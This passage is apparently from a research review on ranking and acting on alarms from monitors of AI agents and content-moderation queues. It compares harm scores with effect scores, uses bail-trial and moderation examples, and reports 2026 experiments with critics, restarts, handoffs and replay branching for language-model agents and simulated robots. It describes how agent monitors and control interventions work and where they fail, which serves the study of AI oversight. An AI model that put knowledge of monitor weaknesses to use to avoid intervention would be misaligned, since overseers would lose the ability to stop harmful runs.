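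The formula can also rank the two groups of agent runs from the first section. Review lowers the probability of harm from 0.60 to 0.57 in Group A and from 0.20 to 0.04 in Group B. Group A ranks first when k is below about 0.75, and Group B ranks first when k is above that, whatever the values of c and r. To prefer Group A, a developer would have to give a harm that occurs after a review at least a quarter less weight than the same harm without one. That weighting may match how a company expects people to assign blame, but it is hard to justify to the person harmed.

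### The Utah bail trial

Imai and colleagues applied these utilities to a randomised trial in four Utah counties. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions use to score a defendant's risk from age and criminal history. The trial randomised whether the judge saw each defendant's PSA. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests and three outcomes: a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime.

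The researchers calculated how the judges' existing decisions, and alternative decision rules, would perform under different utilities. They didn't build a triage score for the court to use, and no judge in the trial saw one.

Judges were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In 52.7% of cases without the PSA, the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release. When judges could see the PSA, the figure was 46.1%, so decisions made with the PSA look better the more harmful cash bail is assumed to be.

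Preliminary results in the January talk suggested that, compared with risk-score utilities, triage utilities made it harder to tell whether judges decided better with or without the PSA when the outcome was new crimes. For missed court dates, the results suggested that triage utilities led to more lenient rules. The fuller analysis in June also showed that the best rule for missed court dates could impose much less bail as k rose. Raising k usually strengthened the case for giving judges the PSA, but weakened it when the outcome was violent crime and the utilities were standard.

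These results show that the choice of utilities can change which policy looks best, but not that a triage score reduces crime or unnecessary bail. As of the January talk, a trial of such a score was still being planned.

When judges have only two possible decisions, random assignment is enough to compare those who saw the PSA with those who did not. Finding the best rule also requires assuming that no hidden factor affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because judges there decided from files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files, including police statements about each arrest.

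The choice between harm and effect also influences how researchers test decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an earlier trial in Wisconsin and found that the PSA did not make a judge's decisions more accurate. They judged accuracy only by what defendants would do if released, so bail counted as correct for anyone who would be rearrested, even if bail would not prevent the rearrest.

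### Harm caused and harm left unprevented

An effect score subtracts the harms that review causes from those it prevents, one for one. Many people would object to giving the two equal weight. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) begin *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* with the trolley problem, in which a driver can let a runaway trolley kill five people or steer it so that it kills one. They also cite the medical principle of "do no harm", under which killing a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to save one.

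Suppose a reviewer pauses a hospital's scheduling agent, and a patient misses urgent treatment that the agent would have arranged correctly. The patient has a complaint against the developer that someone harmed by an undetected error may not have, because the developer's own action made things worse. The argument for weighting the two harms equally is that giving extra weight to harm caused by intervening leads to more harm in total. Patients who don't know which kind of harm they might face have good reason to prefer the policy with the lowest overall risk.

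The statisticians Gelman and Mikhaeil make a similar objection, which Koch, Imai and Strzalecki describe and try to answer in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026). A player must choose between two games of Russian roulette, one with a 1-in-6 chance of death and the other with 1-in-7. If the outcomes are independent, choosing the safer game has a 14.3% chance of preventing a death that the other game would have caused, and an 11.9% chance of causing a death that the other game would have avoided. A utility that gives half weight to lives saved by the safer game reduces the 14.3% to 7.1%, which is less than 11.9%, so it favours the more dangerous game.

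Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can support a different judgment in a bail hearing, where bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of defendants and cause one for about 12%. A judge could reasonably decide that the small net benefit doesn't justify the harm done by state coercion. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, provided they cover what would have happened as well as what did happen.

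The proof shows that unequal weights can be consistent, but it doesn't show that anyone should adopt them. Monitoring resembles roulette when the same users bear both risks and have agreed to the review, but it is more like bail when an intervention harms outsiders who had no say.

Unequal weights also create a statistical problem. In a group of similar cases, let a be the preventable share and b the backlash share. Let G be the value of preventing a harm, B the cost of causing one and c the cost of review. The expected gain from reviewing a case is:

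- gain = Ga − Bb − c = G(a − b) − (B − G)b − c

If B equals G, the middle term disappears and the effect score, a − b, is enough. Otherwise the developer needs to know b separately, and even a perfect randomised trial can't reveal it. Suppose a trial finds harm in 40% of unreviewed cases and 24% of reviewed cases. The effect is 0.16, but b, the backlash share, could be anything from 0 to 24%. If causing a harm counts three times as much as preventing one and review is free, the gain is 0.16 − 2b. Review is then worthwhile if b is below 8% and does more damage than good if b is above 8%, and the trial results are consistent with either.

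Koch and Imai (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*. Even when the decision is as good as random among similar cases, data can determine which of two policies has the lower expected loss in every possible population only if the loss is additive. A loss is additive if the part that depends on the decision is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. Giving extra weight to harm the decision causes breaks this condition, because identifying such harm requires knowing both potential outcomes of the same case.

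The regret terms in the Utah analysis are additive, so they avoid the problem. But Koch and Imai also show that with only two possible decisions, any additive loss ranks policies the same way as some loss based on actual results alone. Regret can help a judge express values in that setting, but there must be at least three possible decisions for it to produce a ranking that no loss based on actual results could. For example, a judge choosing between release, supervision and detention might regret detaining someone for whom supervision would have been enough. A developer choosing between a warning, a pause and a shutdown faces a similar choice.

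Unequal weights cause no difficulty if review never causes harm, since b is then zero. If developers can't assume this, they can work with the range of possible values for b. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss compared with some alternative, such as always treating, never treating or treating perfectly. When they tested this on an invasive heart procedure, the recommended rule varied substantially with the alternative and the weights.

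Sometimes the range is narrow enough to show whether a review is worthwhile. The backlash share can't exceed the share of reviewed cases that end in harm, which is only 4% in Group B. Even if a harm caused counts three times as much as a harm prevented, a free review there gains at least 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 per case.

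## Scores that combine harm, severity and the likely benefit of review

A developer doesn't have to choose between a harm score and an effect score. The expected benefit of a review has several parts, and each can come from a different model:

- expected harm averted = p(x) × L(x) × e(x)

As in the monitor's version of Chow's rule, p is the harm score, L is the loss and e is the fraction of the risk that review removes. Here, though, L counts only future losses, and both L and e can differ between cases. The product of p, L and e is the effect score weighted by severity.

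Developers usually have plenty of data on the probability of harm (p) and very little on the effectiveness of review (e). Content moderation queues mostly assume that review succeeds instead of estimating e. Other designs estimate e from a reviewer's record of right and wrong answers, a randomised experiment, or the outcomes of cases with and without the intervention.

### Expected harm averted

Social media companies rank very large numbers of posts for human review. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views of violating posts times the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but impact is much harder to measure because somebody has to decide how much worse it is to see graphic violence than hate speech.

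Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it prioritises posts by severity, by how quickly people are sharing them and by how likely they are to break its rules. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe a score that combines these factors, called integrity value:

- integrity value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity

Meta assigns a severity number to each type of violation, and a post that breaks no rule gets 0. The true value is unknown until a reviewer has read the post, so the system predicts it from many separate risk models. The prediction includes the probability of a violation, so a post with a 30% chance of a severity-1 violation has an expected severity of 0.3. Meta predicts future views from how views of similar posts grew. The constant stops the system from neglecting severe posts with small audiences.

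Suppose three posts are waiting for review and the constant is 5,000:

| | Violation probability | Severity if violating | Views so far | Future views | Score without constant | Score with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading post | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 5,400 |
| Spreading post | 0.3 | 1 | 200 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 16,500 |
| Severe post | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 51,000 |

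Ranking by probability puts the fading post first and the spreading post last. Integrity value without the constant reverses that order. Removing the spreading post would prevent an expected 15,000 violating views, and removing the fading post only 900, because most of its audience has already seen it. Adding the constant moves the severe post to the top.

Integrity value is closer to an effect score than a violation probability is, because it leaves out harm that has already happened. An agent monitor could similarly count only the files that the agent could still delete.

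However, the formula has no term for the chance that review succeeds, which amounts to setting e to 1. As with a harm score, this makes the ranking wrong only if success rates differ enough. Without the constant, the fading post should rank above the spreading one only if review is about 17 times as likely to succeed on the fading post. That could happen if the spreading post uses slang that reviewers rarely understand, or if it gets most of its views before a reviewer reads it.

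In August 2021, Meta compared a new method of predicting severity with its previous ranking model. With the same reviewer capacity, total integrity value was 13% higher with the new method (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). This total is the sum of the integrity values of all posts sent to review, so it counts all the predicted future views of a violating post as prevented, even if the prediction was too high or users posted copies after the removal.

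Another difficulty is that Meta learns a post's true severity only if a reviewer reads it (the selective labels problem). Its system therefore ranks posts by an optimistic estimate of severity, which adds more to a risk model's prediction when there are few labels to check it against. This sends some unfamiliar kinds of post to reviewers, whose labels improve later predictions.

Reviewing a post later can also be better than reviewing it now. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one text post and one video arrive in every period, and reviewers have time for only one. An unreviewed text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 in its first period and then, with equal probability, either nothing or 6 in each of the next four.

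The expected harm is 15 for a new video and 10 for a new text post. A queue that ranks by expected remaining harm therefore reviews every video and no text posts, which allows an expected harm of 10 per period. Waiting one period to see which videos spread lowers this to 8, made up of 3 from every video and 10 from about half of the text posts.

An accurate score for the effect of reviewing a post now should therefore compare reviewing it now with having the chance to review it later, rather than with never reviewing it. Gocmen and colleagues approximate this by capping predicted future views, so that a small chance of enormous reach counts for less. In simulations with real YouTube view histories and made-up violation probabilities, the capped score prevented as many violating views as existing rules did, while using 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Their model still assumes that a post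 causes no further harm after it is reviewed.

An audit of Twitter suggests that practice can be far from that assumption. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets from one day in September 2022 and simulated a queue that ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. At the staffing levels reported for six languages, reviewers would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets.

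About 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later, and violent or popular ones were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. The audit measured only which tweets disappeared, so the problem could be Twitter's ranking, its reviewers' decisions or a failure to carry out those decisions. If reviewers saw the tweets and left them up, a better ranking by expected harm would have achieved little.

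### Learning to defer

Integrity value treats a post as staying online until somebody reviews it. In many systems a model makes the decision if no person does, so review helps only if the person would decide better than the model. Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate this difference. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train a model to minimise the loss of the whole system:

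- total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

For each case, s is 1 if the model passes the decision to a person and 0 if it decides alone. If the person's loss is the same in every case, the method reduces to rejecting cases at a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, but the person's loss usually varies. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and a doctor who is even worse at it. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would send those cases to the doctor, but the patients would do better if the model decided.

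Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer if:

- P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x)

If asking the person takes time or other resources, their advantage over the model has to be large enough to justify it. Suppose the model is wrong in 30% of contract disputes and the person in 35%, while the model is wrong on 10% of tax questions and the person on 2%. The model errs more often on contract disputes, but sending them to the person would add 5 errors per 100 cases, while sending the tax questions would prevent 8 per 100.

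This is a true effect score if "harm" means a wrong decision. The training data must contain both the correct answer and the person's answer for each case. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that a simple classifier can specialize in the cases the person gets wrong.

In learning to defer, the effect of deferring is easier to estimate than most effects because a model and a person can both answer the same question, which reveals both potential outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows that an evaluator who has the model's answers for deferred cases can calculate how each deferral changed accuracy. Without those answers, the evaluator can compare cases just above and just below the threshold for deferral, but this gives the effect only for cases near the threshold.

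The advantage largely disappears when an agent acts in the world, because a reviewer can be right about a leaked password but too late to prevent harm. The method also assumes that people make errors at the same rate after deployment as in the training data, but a different workload could change that rate. If the "correct" answers come from other reviewers, the data won't show mistakes that all reviewers tend to make.

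Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, apply the idea to a platform whose model keeps or removes every post that nobody reviews. Their formula for the loss that a review can avoid is:

- avoidable loss = min(expected loss per period if kept, expected loss per period if removed) × periods in which people view the post

The formula uses the smaller loss because the model would take the better of the two actions without review. Suppose every post of one type does 1 unit of harm per period. The model correctly removes them all, so review adds nothing. In another type, half the posts do 10 units of harm per period and half do 6 units of good. Keeping them all loses an average of 5 per post and removing them all loses 3, so the model removes them. A reviewer who can tell the harmful posts from the good ones saves an average of 3 per post in each period.

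Reviewers are therefore most useful where the model's best guess is often wrong, which may not be where posts are most harmful. The same would be true of an agent monitor that automatically blocks the most dangerous actions, because reviewing those blocks could release harmless actions but would prevent little additional harm. Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always judge posts correctly, so their formula gives the maximum benefit of a review.

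### Causal post-processing

A team with a good harm score may be reluctant to replace it with an effect model trained on far fewer cases. Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, keep the existing score and adjust it using a randomised experiment. For a monitor, the experiment would have to randomise which cases people review, and record each case's harm score and outcome. If s is the harm score, the three main methods produce these new scores:

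- rescaling: a + b × s
- correction: s − d(s, x)
- effect model: estimated average of Y(0) − Y(1), given s and x

Rescaling starts by sorting cases into bands by harm score. In each band, the developer subtracts the rate of harm among reviewed cases from the rate among unreviewed ones, then fits a straight line to the results. Correction uses a decision tree to divide cases into groups. It subtracts d, the gap between the group's average score and its measured effect. An example with three equally large bands shows the difference:

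| Harm score | Measured effect | Rescaled score | d | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Rescaling brings the scores closer to the size of the real effects but, like recalibration, keeps them in the same order, so the riskiest band still ranks first. Correction moves the middle band ahead of it, where review would prevent two and a half times as much harm.

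The effect model is the most flexible option. It uses the harm score as one input among others, so it can learn, for example, that review helps with risky database commands but not with risky emails.

More flexible methods need more experimental data. In a trial with 1,000 cases and ten bands, each band has about 50 reviewed and 50 unreviewed cases. If about half end in harm, the standard error of the estimated effect in each band is roughly 0.10, which is as large as many effects a developer would want to detect. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that correction and effect models gave the best estimates when experimental data were abundant, while rescaling was preferable when data were scarce. They tested the methods in simulations and on advertising data.

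The best method also depends on the decision. A team that always reviews the top 100 cases only needs to identify them, but a team whose reviews vary in cost, or whose cases vary in severity, needs to know the size of each review's effect so that it can weigh the harm prevented against the expense. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore build separate correction methods for estimating effects, ranking them and deciding which exceed a threshold.

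All three methods estimate the effect of review, but they rely on the trial resembling later use. They also assume that reviewing one case doesn't change the outcome of another. Agents that exchange messages could violate this assumption, because stopping one may change what the others do. A trial also provides little evidence about harms too rare to occur in it. For those harms, a developer may have to measure how well review works on common, milder failures and assume that it works equally well on severe ones.

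### Reporting two numbers

A monitor can also report the expected outcome with the intervention and the expected outcome without it. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, these are Q_intervene(h) and Q_continue(h). If quitting has a value of 0, the controller chooses the action with the largest value:

- max{Q_continue(h), Q_intervene(h), 0}

The difference between the first two values isn't enough to make this choice:

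| | Continue | Intervene | Difference | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run C | −0.60 | −0.50 | 0.10 | Quit |
| Run D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Intervene |

Both runs have the same intervention advantage, but intervening in Run C only makes a bad result slightly less bad. Quitting is best in Run C because the values of intervening and not intervening are both negative. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a controller given both values made better decisions than one given only their difference.

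Two numbers are also easier to reuse. If they are probabilities of harm, a team can change the weight it gives to the burden of review or to harms that occur after review, then recalculate the ranking without retraining the monitor. The team can also use the probability of harm without review as an ordinary harm score.

The design extends to more actions by adding a number for each. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats moderation as a continuing choice among several interventions with uncertain effects, a choice that the platform adjusts as it sees the results. This approach had lower overall losses than the alternatives in two simulated scenarios. But each added action requires data on its effects when used.

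Zhang and colleagues obtained such data by restoring an agent to an earlier point in its run and trying each action from there. Few real systems allow this. A developer with only ordinary logs has to learn the two numbers from different cases. If reviewers mostly received the hardest cases, the logs could make intervention look less useful than it is.

Even with replay, the estimated value of letting the agent continue can be too low. Zhang and colleagues measured this value by letting the agent run to the end without help. In practice, a controller that lets the agent continue can still intervene at the next step, perhaps with better evidence, just as a moderator can wait to see whether a video spreads. A controller that ignores this option may hand off runs too early.

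## Experiments with AI agents and robots: does acting on an alarm improve the outcome?

Researchers can run an agent on the same task in a simulated environment with and without an intervention, then compare the results. Five studies from 2026 do this with language-model agents or simulated robots, and a sixth examines what failure predictors for agents detect. They all measure task failure, such as an unfixed bug or a dropped object, and every intervention is automatic, such as a restart or a handoff to a stronger model. None of them measures serious harm or tests human reviewers.

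### Replay branching

Replay branching reveals both potential outcomes of a run: researchers go back to a point in the run and try a different action. Zhang and colleagues used it in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away:

1. The agent attempts a task while the researchers record every step.
2. The researchers pick a point in the run where a controller might have to decide what to do.
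3. They restart the environment and repeat the recorded actions up to that point. If any step differs from the original run, they discard the copy.
4. From that point, they try each available action: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting.
5. They record the utility of each result.

The regret of each choice is the difference between its result and the best result at that point. The results also serve as labels for training a controller whose only input is the run so far. Once in use, the controller picks one action without running trial branches.

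If the agent and its environment are deterministic, one pair of branches shows which of the four kinds of case a run belongs to. Replay can therefore identify backlash in a single case, which even a perfect randomised trial can't do. But most language models generate text partly at random, so two branches from the same starting point with the same action can end differently. Zhang and colleagues normally ran each branch once. As a check, they ran five branches for each action, continuing and intervening, from each of 72 points. Averaging the repeats changed the best action at three of those points, and the amount by which their controller reduced regret fell only from 0.396 to 0.395.

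Replay also depends on an exact copy of the original state. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robots to saved states. In 3,000 test replays, the robot's joints moved exactly as they had the first time. But a stricter test showed that some restored robots received different sensor input, and the researchers had to rerun those branches. Outside a simulation, an exact copy is often impossible. For example, nobody can restore a stranger's inbox to how it was before the agent sent an email.

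### Recoveries and disruptions

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) compared whole runs instead of branching partway through. Each agent did the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicts failure from the run so far. The researchers trained the critic on 7,636 steps from past runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. Whenever the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without recalibrated probabilities, making four variants.

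The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic and with the best of the four variants:

| | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that need several facts) | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA (research tasks with tools) | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

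Even the best variant cost MiniMax-M2.1 30 percentage points on GAIA. The largest gain anywhere was 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues explain this pattern with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failures that become successes with the critic. The disruption rate, d, is the share of successes that become failures. Then:

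- change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The change is positive when pr exceeds (1 − p)d. Moving every term with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, or:

- p > d/(r + d)

Of the four kinds of case, the preventable share is pr and the backlash share is (1 − p)d, so the change in the success rate, pr − (1 − p)d, is the average effect score. If a critic recovers failures and disrupts successes at the same rate, it helps only agents that fail more than half the time.

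The researchers tested this condition in a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed on 89% of the tasks, which was above the threshold, so the condition predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, all four variants raised the agent's success rate, as predicted. The pilot predicted the size of the gain less well. Undoing actions added 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1.1 to 2.1 points on the full set.

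The pilot's disruption rate comes from very few runs. If the researchers ran every task three times, the agent succeeded in only 16 runs, and the critic disrupted nine of them. A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 33% to 77%, which puts the threshold between 73% and 87%. The 2.8-point gain is also uncertain. It had a p-value of 0.014, but it came from the best of four variants. If the p-value is uncorrected, adjusting for four comparisons raises it to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

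Much of the damage came from interrupting agents that needed no help. Every disruption the researchers analysed followed an intervention in the first two steps of a run that would have succeeded almost immediately. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, one agent first gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead. MiniMax-M2.1 often kept retrying until it had no steps left, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

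The critic's accuracy did little to limit these losses. On HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B scored 57% with no interventions, 51% when the critic chose the moments to intervene, and 49% when interventions came at random at the same rate.

### Changes that happen by chance

Vasudev and colleagues count a recovery or disruption whenever a task ends differently with the critic than without it. They don't subtract cases where a second run without the critic would also have ended differently, and such cases are common. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Across ten repetitions with identical settings, an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. The rate varied even at the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word.

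Suppose an intervention has no effect, and the agent succeeds on a task with probability q. The chance that the first run fails and the second succeeds is q(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Apparent recoveries and disruptions therefore cancel on average, so random variation doesn't create a false gain or loss. But it does make both the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d look too high. If m is the average of q(1 − q) over all tasks and p is the agent's failure rate, then r = m/p and d = m/(1 − p), which makes the threshold d/(r + d) equal to p. Random variation therefore pulls the threshold towards the agent's own failure rate.

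A rough check suggests that chance accounts for many of the changes. Vasudev and colleagues report that choosing the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA by 11 points. If both were ordinary runs, chance alone would produce about 11 recoveries and 11 disruptions per 100 tasks. In one batch of 100 tasks with the critic, they counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. Chance could account for all 11 disruptions, and a second attempt without the critic would probably have recovered more than 7 tasks. MiniMax-M2.1's losses were large in every repetition, so chance can't explain them.

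### The same alarms with a different response

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, studied agents that fix problems in real software. Their monitor reads the problem description and the agent's most recent steps, and stops a run that looks likely to fail. The same agent then starts again, either from nothing (a cold restart) or with access to the code edits from the stopped run, which it can inspect, apply or ignore.

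The researchers set the monitor to stop up to about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. For the agent Qwen3.6-27B, which succeeds in 66.6% of runs without a monitor, the results were:

| | Cold restart | Restart with old edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged failures that then succeeded | 20.2% | 28.9% |
| Flagged successes that then failed | 27.5% | 8.8% |
| Share of flagged runs that must be failures to break even | 58% | 23% |
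| Overall success rate | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Extra tokens used | 18.2% | 43.8% |

The break-even row applies the condition p > d/(r + d) to the flagged runs alone, where p is the share of those runs that were heading for failure (59%). A better monitor can raise p, while a better response raises r or lowers d. With a cold restart, the alarms barely broke even. When the response was to offer the old edits, the same alarms led to 26 more successes in 500 runs than the agent achieved alone.

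A cold restart is also close to the do-nothing intervention in the calculation above, because the agent tries again. The restart's break-even share of 58% is almost equal to the 59% of flagged runs that were failing, as the calculation predicts.

A response that helps one agent can hurt another. Written advice from a stronger model during the runs raised the success rate of a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. Acting on an alarm can be worthwhile even when it prevents no failures. Ending flagged runs without a restart saved 15% to 20% of all tokens across four agents, using a stricter setting that stopped only about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

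### Robots and the break-even false-alarm rate

False alarms waste time because a robot that stops needlessly has to reset and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. They recorded 1,562 attempts at handling objects, of which 262 failed. They saved the robot's state every 8 or 10 steps and ran 128,340 branches from the saved points. In each branch, the robot either carried on or first followed a short script in which it paused, let go of any object, pulled back and settled.

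In this study, a point counts as recoverable if at least one available action has at least a 50% chance of success. Of 66 failures by one model, OpenVLA-OFT, 14 had a recoverable point when the robot could only carry on, and 34 did when it could also use the script. Whether a failing attempt is recoverable can therefore depend on which responses are available. The script wasn't always the better response. For a deliberately weakened version of the model, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable point if the robot carried on, compared with 41 if it used the script.

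Recoverable points also tended to come early. Among the 14 failures that OpenVLA-OFT could have recovered from by carrying on, the last recoverable point came at a median of step 44 out of 220. Every monitor raised most of its alarms after that point. About 73% of alarms raised at random times would also have come too late, so this doesn't show that the monitors were especially slow.

The researchers then calculated when it pays to stop an attempt and start again. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, D the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and f the share of successful attempts that trigger a false one. Let S be the average cost saved by stopping a failing attempt early, and A the extra cost of stopping one that would have succeeded. Stopping pays when:

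- p × D × S > (1 − p) × f × A

The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore:

- f* = [p/(1 − p)] × (D × S)/A

S includes only the time the failing attempt would still have taken, because the robot has to start again whether or not the monitor stops that attempt. A is the time needed to reset and do the task again from the start, minus the time the interrupted attempt would still have needed.

The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts at the harder tasks, so p/(1 − p) is 0.159. A failure that runs to the time limit carries a time penalty of 0.227, and a needless stop carries a penalty of about 1.24. Even a detector that catches every failure at the first step has a break-even false-alarm rate of only 0.159 × 0.227/1.24, or 2.9%. The exact limit depends on when the false alarms occur, and lies between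 2.8% and 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and between 2.0% and 2.4% for the other model, π0.5.

Real monitors can tolerate fewer false alarms because they catch failures later. One monitor, which raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133, which lowers its break-even rate to 1.0%. Its false-alarm rate on new attempts was 7.25%, above the 5% target. Acting on its alarms increased the effort per completed task, measured in resets, by 0.08, or about 28%. Answering alarms with the script instead of a reset cut the monitors' added effort by a factor of 3 to 13, but none of them clearly did better than ignoring the alarms on the two main sets of tasks.

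The usual measures of detection and timing showed little sign of these losses. Results favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons on those measures, but in none of 15 on the cost measure. Many of the comparisons overlap, so they are not independent tests. All 262 failures were also timeouts, so counting an attempt's steps is enough to predict failure with an AUROC of 1.

These limits depend on how often the robot fails and how bad each failure is. With weakened models that failed more often, one monitor reduced total losses in three of six tests. The calculation also assumes that a failing robot wastes time but breaks nothing. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and stopping immediately prevented that damage, the same formula would raise a perfect detector's limit for OpenVLA-OFT from about 3% to about 14%. A monitor for serious harm could therefore raise many more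 false alarms than a monitor for wasted time and still be worth using, provided that stopping prevents the harm.

### Training a controller on the results of intervening

The results so far concern alarms that predict failure. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a controller learns from the results of intervening instead. Their controller reads 26 features of a run, such as its length, the latest action and the agent's stated confidence, and chooses between continuing, handing off to an expert and quitting. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, minus small costs for steps and handoffs. The researchers trained the controller on different labels from the same ALFWorld branches:

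| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and utility of handing off | 0.069 |

The first five rows use the same features, model type and method of choosing thresholds. Changing only the label, from failure to the utility of handing off, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The intervention advantage did less well, probably because it can't show when quitting is best. In these data, when the expert was likely to fail, the agent usually was too, so a low utility for handing off was a good sign that the controller should quit.

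High failure scores covered two situations that called for different actions. Above a score of 0.7, the best action was to hand off at 46% of the decision points and to quit at 48%. As the theory predicts, recalibration didn't separate the two situations. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from scores to probabilities, cut the calibration error of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

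The expert in this experiment was ALFWorld's built-in planner, which fails only if it finds no plan or runs out of steps. When the researchers stopped the planner after two steps, the failure label gave a regret of 0.232, lower on average than any single label based on the handoff (0.304 to 0.358). Only predicting both utilities gave a lower regret, at 0.106. Training on a single result of intervening may therefore be a poor choice when the intervention rarely completes the task.

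A live test on 300 new tasks used a more realistic expert, OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Rule | Handoffs | Success | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Follow the failure score | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Follow the controller trained on branch outcomes | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
| Quit after one step | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The controller trained on branch outcomes succeeded more often than using the failure score, with fewer handoffs, and more often than handing off every task. But its average utility was barely higher than that of quitting after one step, because a failure subtracts as much utility as a success adds, and more than a quarter of its runs failed.

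The benefit was much smaller on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the model check its own answer. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, where the 95% interval includes zero. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results as if checking always gave the right answer. The benefit rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. Weak checking probably limited the benefit on GSM8K, whereas on HotpotQA the failure score may already have been enough for most decisions.

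Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a controller on paired branches in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, but for a milder intervention. They gave an ALFWorld agent an outdated description of its surroundings and tested a refresh, where the agent looks again. The branches with and without the refresh started from the same state, and the agent always chose its most likely next word, which should remove most chance differences between them.

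Across 106 tasks with an out-of-date description, a refresh rescued 17 (16%) and harmed 10 (9%), so the net gain was only 7 tasks even though 27 outcomes changed. When the description was correct, a refresh rescued 2 tasks and harmed 6. In a separate test, a refresh rescued ten tasks, and eight of them were still rescued when the researchers hid the new description from the agent. New information therefore doesn't explain all the rescues, and part of the benefit may come from any extra step that changes the agent's course.

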